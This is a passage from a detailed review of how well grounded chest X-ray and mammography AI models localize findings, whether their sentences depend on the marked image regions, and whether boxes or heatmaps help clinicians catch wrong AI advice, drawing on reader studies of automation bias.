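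The main comparison included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding. On average, the best heatmap method still overlapped the reference about a quarter less than the human readers did. For lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, the shortfall was 76%. Heatmaps did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

For collapse and consolidation, the heatmaps overlapped the reference better than the human readers did. This is more likely due to low agreement among the radiologists than to outstanding heatmaps, because the five readers in the eye-tracking study agreed little on the same two findings.

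The network distinguished X-rays with tubes, pacemakers or other devices from those without almost perfectly (0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but its heatmaps located the devices poorly, with an average IoU of 0.163.

Part of this could be blur, because a heatmap may centre on the right spot but spread too widely. Saporta and colleagues therefore also measured the hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's strongest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. In one example, a heatmap for fluid around the lung had an IoU of only 0.078 but still scored a hit. If blur were the main problem, the gap between the heatmaps and the human readers should have narrowed on this measure. Instead it was slightly wider, at 29%, and many heatmaps were strongest in the wrong place. For devices, the strongest point fell inside the outline only 36% of the time.

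They could not tell whether the networks or the heatmap methods were at fault. The result also doesn't apply to grounded models, which learn from boxes. However, the hit rate would be worth using for boxes too, by checking whether a box's centre falls on the lesion. A 40-by-40 box centred on the small nodule would then pass and the lung box would usually fail, which is much closer to what a reader needs.

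### Scoring the sentence and the box together

Tests that give the model a finding and ask for its location leave out a problem that matters in practice, which is that the model may have invented the finding. Bannur and colleagues designed a measure called RadFact that covers both the words and the boxes of a grounded report. It works in three steps:

1. A language model takes one sentence from the generated report and decides whether the radiologist's report supports it. If so, it lists the sentences that provide the support.
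2. If the generated sentence has boxes, software checks whether at least half of their area lies inside the boxes of those supporting sentences.
3. The whole procedure then runs in reverse, starting from each sentence in the radiologist's report and looking for support in the generated one.

Checking the model's sentences against the radiologist's gives precision, which falls when the model invents findings, and checking in the other direction gives recall, which falls when the model omits them. In a check of the first step, the language model was right 92% of the time about whether a sentence was supported.

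Bannur and colleagues used RadFact to score MAIRA-2 on 1,231 X-rays from GR-Bench, a private American collection, and on 915 from PadChest-GR.

| What RadFact counts | GR-Bench: precision / recall | PadChest-GR: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences whose words have support | 74.1% / 72.8% | 56.0% / 51.4% |
| Boxes in the right place, among boxed sentences whose words have support | 68.8% / 90.6% | 80.2% / 76.6% |
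| Words and boxes both right, among all boxed sentences | 33.5% / 34.2% | 37.1% / 23.8% |

MAIRA-2's boxes score well in the middle row, but that row excludes every box attached to an unsupported sentence. A clinician couldn't exclude those boxes, so the bottom row is closer to what they would experience. In that row, only about one boxed sentence in three is both supported and correctly boxed.

Better box placement alone would fix only a minority of MAIRA-2's failures. Of every 100 boxed sentences it wrote for GR-Bench, about 49 made supported claims (33.5 ÷ 0.688). About 34 of those also had acceptable boxes, and 15 did not. The other 51 made unsupported claims. On PadChest-GR, 37 of every 100 were right in both respects, 9 made supported claims but had faulty boxes, and 54 made unsupported claims.

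"Unsupported" is a strict standard because a sentence can fail it by correctly reporting a pneumothorax but missing that it has improved, or by making a true observation that the radiologist chose not to mention. The chest radiologist who reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports accepted 91% of the sentences, but many sentences in a typical report describe normal findings, which have no boxes and are often easier to get right.

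Unlike IoU, RadFact checks boxes in two directions, which detect different mistakes. The 40-by-40 box around the nodule fails on precision because only a quarter of it lies inside the radiologist's box, but it passes on recall because it contains the radiologist's entire box. MAIRA-2's results on GR-Bench, with 69% precision and 91% recall, fit this pattern. Its boxes usually covered the finding but were often too large, perhaps because most of its grounded training reports came from the set with fewer and larger boxes.

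A model's score for box placement can also rise while its reports become less accurate. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without ordinary, unboxed reports, the share of its sentences with any support fell from 74% to 69%. Among the supported sentences, the share with correctly placed boxes rose from 68% to 74%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The findings the model still got right may have been the easier ones to locate.

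In a test of the boxes alone, MAIRA-2 received the radiologist's own sentences and added only the boxes. On PadChest-GR, 63.5% of the area it marked was inside the official boxes, and it covered 66.9% of the official area. These figures imply an IoU (the shared area divided by the total area that either set of boxes covers) of roughly 0.48, calculated as 1 ÷ (1/0.635 + 1/0.669 − 1).

The second radiologists' median was 0.530. The comparison is loose because one figure is a median and the other comes from overall percentages. Still, it suggests that MAIRA-2 places boxes nearly as consistently as a radiologist when it is given a correct sentence, although in practice it has to write the sentence itself.

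### A radiologist's grades for ARIVE

Huang and colleagues asked an experienced radiologist to grade ARIVE's crops and written reasoning for 100 cases from 1 to 5. For the accuracy of the locations, 50% of cases received a 5, 31% a 4, 18% a 3 and 1% a 2. The radiologist rated ARIVE higher on how well the final report could be traced back to the reasoning, giving 90% of cases a 5.

The radiologist attributed the lower grades partly to crops that cut off some of the left lung or the heart. Cutting off part of an organ can matter more than making the box too large. If the crop misses a small amount of fluid at the edge of the lung, that evidence is missing from the crop for both the reader and the next step of the model's reasoning, although the model can still use the full X-ray.

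These grades come from one person and have no fixed threshold, so they aren't comparable with an IoU score. They also concern anatomy, so a crop of the entire right lung could receive a 5 in a patient with a small nodule.

ARIVE is much less reliable at choosing smaller regions. Huang and colleagues compared its choice of regions on 636 X-rays with the reference, using a score that penalises both unnecessary requests and missed regions and reaches 1 for a perfect match. ARIVE did well on the left and right lungs, but it scored 0.226 for the upper zone of the right lung, up from 0.083 before the round of reinforcement learning.

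## Does the sentence depend on the region shown?

A model can put its box in the right place and still base its sentence on something else, such as the referral note. To find out, researchers have to change the region and see whether the sentence changes. Several groups ran such tests on medical models in 2026, mostly models that answer yes-or-no questions. Nobody appears to have published one on the boxes that MAIRA-2, MedRegA or ARIVE draw beside their sentences, so the evidence on those systems is indirect.

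### Removing and inserting a finding

Consider again the model that writes "nodule in the right upper lobe" for a patient whose referral note mentions a nodule there. A basic test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original X-ray and keep the report.
2. Remove the nodule from the image, leave the note and the instructions as they were, and run the model again.
3. Return to the original X-ray, make the same kind of change to an area of equal size and shape elsewhere, and run the model a third time.
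4. Compare the three reports.

The third step is a control, because a model might drop the nodule simply because the image looks tampered with. The expected results are:

| Why the model reports a nodule | Original | Nodule removed | Equal area changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects the nodule at the marked spot | Reported | Not reported | Reported |
| It copies the referral note | Reported | Reported | Reported |
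| Either, but it drops findings whenever an image looks altered | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The simplest way to remove a nodule from an X-ray is to cover it with a black rectangle. But ordinary X-rays don't have black rectangles over the lung, so the model's response may reveal little about how it handles normal images. Inpainting software instead fills the area with invented tissue that resembles the surroundings. This looks more natural but can leave part of the nodule behind or add artifacts. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues found that the quality of the filled-in area was associated with the quality of models' captions, so a poor repair might by itself change a report.

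A model can also produce the same sentence after the region is erased because the rest of the image still supports it. For example, if researchers erase only the pale patch of a collapsed lobe, the model may correctly infer the collapse from the displaced structures around it.

Researchers can also add a nodule to a healthy X-ray and check whether the model produces the sentence and a box. This tests whether a visible nodule is enough to produce the sentence, whereas removing a nodule tests whether the sentence depends on it. A model could pass the insertion test and still copy from the note whenever there is one. Artificial nodules may also be easier to detect than real ones.

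### Moving the box

Moving the box tests whether the sentence depends on the box, which is narrower than testing whether it depends on that part of the image. The test only makes sense if the box comes before the text. For example, when ARIVE requests a crop of a right lung that contains a nodule, researchers could give it a crop of another patient's healthy right lung. If ARIVE still describes the nodule, the description didn't come from the crop, but it could have come from the whole X-ray, which ARIVE also receives. MAIRA-2 produces each sentence before its box, so moving the box can't affect the sentence, and researchers would have to alter the image instead.

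A changed sentence can also be ambiguous. If researchers move the box to the left lung and the model then writes "left", it may have responded only to the box's coordinates and not to the crop. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing the crop but keeping the coordinates.

In the closest published experiment, Le-Duc and colleagues gave a model the boxes doctors had drawn on brain scans, which barely improved its diagnoses.

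*Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026) describes a similar problem in a CT report generator that receives hints about findings in its prompt. The classifier that produced the hints had an F1 score of 0.544. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that are reported, and a perfect score is 1. The generator scored 0.438 when trained with these hints and 0.440 without any hints. When the training hints came from the correct answers instead, the generator relied on them too heavily. Depending on how it was trained, a model may therefore ignore the information it receives about a region or rely on it too heavily.

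### Swapping the whole image

A model that doesn't use the image can't be using a region of it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were multimodal models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image. The researchers kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite.

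The multimodal model LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4, another of these models, changed 15.0% of its correct answers about the original X-ray when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct and 13.6% when it didn't, so its answers hardly depended on the image. The other three models and the classifier did use the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

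These systems may have misread the new X-ray in the remaining cases, so those cases don't show that they ignored the image. The classifier also failed to switch in about 40% of cases, even though it never receives the wording of the question.

Ordinary accuracy scores hide these differences. One of the language models that received no image scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the multimodal models. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered "yes". A high score on a test with mostly positive cases is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the image.

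Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the regions that radiologists had marked for each finding. The systems' confidence scores were no higher for correct answers that depended on the marked region than for those that didn't. A clinician therefore couldn't use the score to tell which answers came from the visible finding.

### Erasing the lesion

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test so far. The researchers used 219 images in which experts had outlined lesions, including colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds, and MRI and CT scans. They erased each lesion with inpainting, and made a control image by filling in an area of the same shape elsewhere. Nine commercial models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4, then answered a yes-or-no question about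 each image.

The models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that still contained the lesion. After software erased the lesion, they still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images. When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with a plain grey one, every model returned a request for a better image and none reported a finding, so their answers were not based on the question alone. Either something else in the picture led the models to report the lesion, or the software had not removed all of it.

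To check the erasures, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist looked at 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited. They still found the lesion on 16, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably correct readings. On the 20 images the specialists accepted as clear, the models reported the lesion 43% of the time (uncertainty range 32% to 56%). That is the better figure to rely on, although the sample is small.

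The wording of the question may also matter. The models reported 27% of the erased polyps when asked about polyps, but 52% when asked about any abnormality. However, the two questions were asked about different images, and "yes" to the broader question could be correct if the image contained another abnormality. Like the broader question, drafting a report does not specify which finding to look for, so the 27% figure may not apply to models that do this.

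Gurram and colleagues summarise dependence on the lesion in one number:

evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images on which the model drops the finding − share of control images on which it drops the finding

A model drops the finding when it answers "absent" or leaves the decision to someone else. The gap is 1 for a model whose answers follow the lesion perfectly, and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or reacts only to the editing itself. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

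The researchers then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was still right on 84.9% of the images with a lesion, and its gap was 0.76. In a related test, an early version of the model stopped reporting 4% of lesions after an edit elsewhere in the image, 20% after half of the lesion was erased, and 87% after all of it was erased. When the researchers pasted the original lesion back into the erased image, the model stopped reporting only 7%. These results are hard to explain if the model was only detecting edits.

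But MedScope-4B's success did not carry over to unedited images. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, each showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view. On the equivalent measure for these pairs, MedScope-4B scored 0.24, no better than the model it was built from, while a version of Gemini 4 scored 0.47. The training had taught MedScope-4B to respond to erased lesions without making it better at telling real frames with polyps from real frames without them. A developer who trains a model on erased images therefore can't rely on an erasure test to show that the model uses the evidence in ordinary scans.

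Training on unedited images helped more. A later version, also trained on ordinary colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays, scored 0.61 on pairs from a new hospital, compared with 0.42 for MedScope-4B.

The models could add a box to their answers, but the researchers edited the areas that experts had outlined rather than the models' boxes. The results therefore show how much the answers depended on the lesion, but not whether a model's box marked the evidence it had used.

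### Hiding regions from report generators

Two studies ran related tests on models that write whole reports. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, covered disease regions on chest X-rays from two public collections and compared the reports of eight models before and after. They looked for two kinds of failure:

- **Direct shortcut:** the model still reports a finding after the researchers have hidden the evidence for it.
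- **Contextual shortcut:** the model stops reporting a visible finding after the researchers have hidden a different disease that appeared with it.

If a model stops mentioning fluid at the base of the lungs when the enlarged heart is hidden, it may have been inferring the fluid partly from the heart. This isn't always a fault, because radiologists also consider findings together, but a box around only the fluid would leave out part of the model's evidence.

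How often the models took shortcuts varied widely between models and between the two collections. The models with the best reports did not necessarily depend most on the right regions, so a hospital can't assume that a model with a high report score has based each finding on the visible evidence. As in the study of erased lesions, the hidden regions came from existing annotations rather than from boxes the models had drawn for their own sentences.

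Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, in *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, tested how much image detail a chest X-ray report generator needs. The model divides each image into 1,369 patches and converts each patch into a set of numbers. When the researchers averaged these sets into one before passing it to the language model, the reports scored just as well. Averaging only 14 randomly chosen patches worked nearly as well. Removing particular regions made the reports only modestly worse.

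Lechuga López and colleagues infer that the model relies more on coarse information about the whole image than on precise locations. If so, a second program that drew a tight box for each sentence would imply that the sentences were based on much more precise locations than they were. But image encoders usually mix information between patches before this point, so even 14 patches may carry information about a nodule elsewhere in the image. Scores for whole reports are also not very sensitive to one small finding, so a model could miss every faint nodule without its average score changing much.

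### Do regions improve the output?

Developers of grounded models have mostly tested whether using regions raises scores. The largest gain comes from MedRegA's Regional CoT, in which the model first locates abnormal areas and then receives their coordinates along with the question. Wang and colleagues report that this raised the model's F1 score for diagnosing spine X-rays from 30.16% to 61.75%. The scores also rose from 11.89% to 19.74% for adult chest X-rays, 6.33% to 16.49% for children's chest X-rays, and 9.99% to 12.91% for mammograms. On general questions about medical scans, the score rose from 82.06% to 85.32%.

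The large gain for spine X-rays suggests that the first pass contributes something useful. That could be the location, but the model also gets a second attempt at the image and a strong hint that something is abnormal. The number and shape of the boxes may also suggest a diagnosis. For instance, a model might infer a worn disc from a narrow box between two vertebrae without using the pixels inside it.

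Wang and colleagues compared the model with and without its boxes, but not with boxes in the wrong places. If random boxes also raised the spine score to 60%, nearly all of the gain would come from something other than location. If they left it at 30%, location would be the likely cause. This control matters because, in Shrestha and colleagues' study of everyday photographs, training with irrelevant regions improved accuracy as much as training with relevant ones.

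Even with that control, an average gain would not show whether a particular sentence depended on the marked region. The boxes might help the model with 30 patients out of 100 and make no difference for the other 70, yet they would look equally relevant in all 100 outputs.

In *Does Grounding Improve Radiology Report Generation?* (2026), Aas-Alas, Albiol and Paredes built a report generator from an image encoder and GPT-2, an older language model. They gave it boxes around anatomy and disease in the PadChest-GR X-rays, and its reports improved on measures of both wording and clinical accuracy. The best version received the full image and a mask of the marked regions.

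This is good evidence that regions can help a model write reports. But the researchers supplied the regions as input, whereas MAIRA-2 must produce its own. A box around disease also reveals that disease is present, which could improve a report even if the model learned little from the pixels inside.

Aas-Alas and colleagues found that incomplete or inaccurate regions also helped. This is encouraging for practical use, because models often draw imperfect boxes, but it does not show how much of the benefit depends on exact location.

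### ARIVE's crops and its written reasoning

Huang and colleagues compared a version of ARIVE that learned to reason in text alone with one that also learned to request crops of the X-ray. On 142 X-rays, the crops raised the F1 score for findings in the reasoning from 0.369 to 0.463, but for findings in the final report only from 0.455 to 0.472. On a larger set, the version with crops also made slightly fewer clinically important errors, according to the GREEN score (0.320 against 0.314 for text-only reasoning). But a version that wrote the report directly, without reasoning, scored higher than both, at 0.335. ARIVE overtook it only after reinforcement learning, with 0.360.

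These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they show the average effect of training with crops but not how replacing one of the crops in a given report would affect that report.

Experiments with the rewards used in reinforcement learning also show that region accuracy can improve while report accuracy falls. Removing the reward for correct findings in the report improved ARIVE's regions but made its findings less accurate, and removing the reward for correct findings in the reasoning had a similar but smaller effect. In the second case, the average overlap (IoU) with the reference regions rose from 0.474 to 0.479, while the report's F1 score fell from 0.505 to 0.481. The changes in overlap are small for a test on 142 X-rays and could be partly due to chance. Still, they give no reason to assume that a model with more accurate regions also writes better-founded sentences.

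Huang and colleagues also used a language model to compare 597 claims in ARIVE's reports with the reasoning that came before them. The reasoning fully supported 572 of the claims (95.8%), partly supported 23 and contradicted two. The reports fully kept 412 of the 449 positive or uncertain findings in the reasoning and left out 23, including eight about tubes or other devices and five about pneumonia.

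This measures consistency between two texts by the same model. ARIVE has access to its reasoning when it writes the report, so it can score well by copying. Even a model that received no image could reach 100% by inventing findings and repeating them in the report. The check would still detect a report that departed from the reasoning, in which case the reasoning would be useless as an explanation.

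In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, ARIVE drew a box around the heart and described it as mildly enlarged in both its reasoning and its report. The radiologist's report did not mention enlargement. A consistency check would still have counted the claim as fully supported, because the box was around the right organ and ARIVE's reasoning matched its report.

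## Do marked regions help clinicians reject wrong AI output?

Researchers don't need to know what an AI relied on to count how often clinicians catch its mistakes. They usually run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same scans with or without a marked region. Some of the AI's advice is wrong, by accident or by design. If the marks help clinicians check the advice, those who see them should reject more of the wrong advice than those who don't.

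Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether marked regions help clinicians reject wrong AI output. Most of the AI's advice is right, so a clinician who agrees with it more often can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of its mistakes. The type of mistake also matters, because a false alarm usually comes with a mark that the clinician can check, while a missed cancer has no mark.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) states that medical professionals tend to follow incorrect suggestions, especially when they have little information with which to question them. A box marking a region of the image adds such information, so it is reasonable to expect it to help.

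### How strongly wrong advice influences radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

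*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a mammogram-reading study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms.

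According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to hospitals, because the AI suggestions were staged and wrong unusually often. They still show how much a box would have to help clinicians reject wrong suggestions.

### Boxes and staged advice on chest X-rays

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot experiment, which the MAIRA-2 paper cites when it suggests that boxes help people verify findings. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

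One of the researchers chose the supposed AI result for each X-ray, either "Normal" or "Abnormal". The result appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud. These results included four missed cancers and eight false alarms. One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the analysis covers only the other five.

The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the second and third, they had results without boxes. They believed that the hospital would keep the AI result in the patient's file in one of these sessions and delete it in the other. In the last session, a box surrounded the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal", and they again believed that the hospital would keep the result on file.

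| Radiologists' errors | No AI | No box, result kept | No box, result deleted | Box, result kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, when the AI wrongly said "Normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded CT scans, when the AI wrongly said "Abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Boxes reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25). But the AI had called these X-rays normal, so they had no boxes, and the radiologists can't have caught the AI's errors by looking inside one.

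When the AI raised a false alarm, drawing a box around the region it had flagged lowered the radiologists' error rate only from 86.0% to 80.5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Telling them that the hospital would delete the AI's result lowered the rate just as much without any box. Some radiologists may have ordered the scan to avoid having a disagreement with the AI on record, a concern that a box doesn't address.

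Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on some images and so left more attention for the rest. That is possible, but the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times. The improvements were also small. Missed cancers fell by two or three out of 20 decisions (five radiologists reading four X-rays), and unneeded scans fell by about two out of 40.

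Boxes had a much clearer effect when the AI was right. When it correctly called a cancer abnormal, the radiologists followed up more often if they saw a box than if they didn't (p < 0.001).

### More agreement with right advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested marks only on correct advice. They gave 223 physicians in the US and Canada eight chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis, and analysed the answers for six. Each physician saw half of the X-rays with arrows pointing to the relevant area. The arrows raised the share of correct diagnoses by 5.66 percentage points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine. The gain was 3.41 points among radiologists, which could be due to chance.

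All the advice was correct, so any physician who agreed with it was right. The arrows may have helped people see the disease or made them more willing to agree, and either would produce the same scores. Gaube and colleagues think their participants would also have failed to dismiss wrong advice, because physicians in their previous experiment often failed to.

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 American physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from an invented AI, which was right about six and wrong about two. Three in five of the physicians were radiologists, and most were still in training. Some saw a box around the area that supposedly informed the advice, while the others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation.

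When the AI's advice was right, 92.8% of physicians' diagnoses were correct with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, 23.6% were correct with boxes and 26.1% with example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of the boxes varied by case. One patient had dislocated the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone, but the AI reported a thickened patch in the lining of the lung. In that case, 3 of 23 physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 9 of 30 with example images. In another case, the AI mistook a broken rib for a nodule, and 6 of 27 physicians with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with 2 of 31 with example images.

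Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes (about 19 seconds) than when they saw example images (about 23 seconds), whether the advice was right or wrong. But they didn't rate the advice with boxes as clearly more useful or feel more confident in their diagnoses, so they probably wouldn't have noticed the boxes' influence.

The boxes raised physicians' accuracy to 75.7% across all cases, only slightly above the 75.3% they would have reached by accepting all of the AI's advice without looking at the X-rays.

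In the experiment, boxes worked better than example images when the advice was right. No group received advice without explanations, so the results don't show how boxes compare with advice alone.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with a real AI and heatmaps instead of boxes. The researchers randomly divided 113 American radiologists into two groups. Both groups looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Both saw the AI's score for each X-ray, and one group also saw a heatmap.

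The heatmap group had higher balanced accuracy (83.8%, compared with 79.1%), a measure that gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists with heatmaps wrongly reported a lesion on about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays, compared with about 14 for the other group.

Radiologists followed correct AI advice more often with heatmaps than without (82.1% compared with 72.4%), but they overruled wrong advice less often (50.8% compared with 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but this was true only in their experiment with factory workers.

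The drop in overruling may be due to chance because, judging from its accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five X-rays, with two missed lesions and three false alarms. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that heatmaps help radiologists catch errors. The gain may also not carry over to boxes, because most of the correct advice was that an X-ray was clear, in which case a model like MAIRA-2 would draw no box.

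The factory workers were inspecting circuit boards for faults such as missing components. With heatmaps, they overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% without them. A worker can usually tell whether a component is missing by looking at the highlighted spot, but a radiologist looking at a faint patch on a lung may remain unsure and be swayed by the AI's opinion. Marks seem to help most when people can check the AI's answer by looking, as they can with a route drawn through a maze.

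Marks can still be the better choice overall despite these trade-offs. In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points relative to example images when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. Boxes would therefore give higher total accuracy as long as the AI was right more than 25% of the time. For Senoner and colleagues' radiologists, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 42%, which any AI fit for a hospital exceeds.

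A hospital could therefore add marks and measure a real improvement even though its radiologists catch a smaller share of the AI's errors. This would become dangerous if the AI got worse. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the breast radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI that works well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

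### Heatmaps that highlight the wrong part of the body

An AI error should be easiest to catch when the mark itself looks wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this. In their experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

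Each participant judged some cases alone, some with a reasonably accurate AI, and some with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which for this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps may therefore have helped a little against the biased AI, recovering about 2 of the 11 points lost, but the uncertainty range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

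To use a heatmap over the bones as a clue about the model, a clinician has to know that the colours show what influenced the prediction, realise that bones are little help in diagnosing pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless for this patient. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

A box in a grounded report is more direct than a heatmap because it marks where the pneumonia is supposed to be. A box labelled "pneumonia" over the spine is plainly wrong, and clinicians might reject it more readily than a heatmap there. But MAIRA-2 fits its boxes to sentences it has already generated, so a false report of pneumonia would probably come with a box around something in the lung that resembles pneumonia.

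### Heatmaps and altered advice on mammograms

The most encouraging result comes from a team led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and heatmaps, waiting at least a month between sessions. The AI was real, but the researchers secretly shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, making those recommendations wrong but believable.

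For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision. They followed it in 65 of 180 decisions (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The rate fell most among the two least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced readers still followed about one in six of the altered recommendations.

For the other half, the radiologists recorded their own reading before seeing the advice. They then changed a correct reading to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Reading the image first, which should protect against anchoring, made hardly any difference here. Pesapane's team still recommends making and recording a first reading without AI. The record at least makes any later change visible.

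The true effect of the heatmaps may be smaller than these counts suggest. The team's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, gives an odds ratio of 0.56, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24% rather than 17.8%. The study also had only two radiologists at each level of experience.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps more useful. They changed the model's recommendation but presumably kept the heatmap from its original calculation. If the model had detected a suspicious mass and the researchers lowered the mass's category, the heatmap would still have highlighted it, and a careful radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same calculation, so they are more likely to agree.

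### When the AI misses a cancer

Readers may take a missing mark as reassurance. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI outlined any region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

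Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI failed to mark it in 14 of them. On those 14 mammograms, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six.

Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second on these mammograms with the AI and 0.47 without it. Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort, as Hall reports. But the difference is only about one fewer point every half minute, which seems too little to explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they had found without the AI. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. If so, telling radiologists to search the whole image would not be enough.

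On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore correctly cleared three of these women without the AI and five or six with it. False alarms had the opposite effect in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

The scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. A score of 10 out of 100 suggests the spot is probably harmless. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists heard the word "Abnormal" read aloud, which conveys much less doubt. A low score could therefore help readers dismiss a marked region that they might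 accept under a confident label.

Alternatively, the AI may simply have made readers less inclined to call women back, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found this pattern in a set of mammograms where half of the women had cancer. Their AI gave a positive or negative result for each woman and marked suspicious areas. When readers used it, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it was less likely to give a positive result than readers who were seeing many cancers.

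Neither experiment compared advice with and without marks, so the marks may not have caused the fall in sensitivity. An AI output of "normal" without marks might have had the same effect.

Computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks mammograms, caused similar problems. Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers who used the software identified 21% of the cancers it had missed, while a separate group without it identified 46%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a paper on why people overlook rare targets, summarises later research as showing that accurate marks help people find rare cancers but inaccurate ones make them miss more, and that the size of the effect depends partly on what people have been told about the software.

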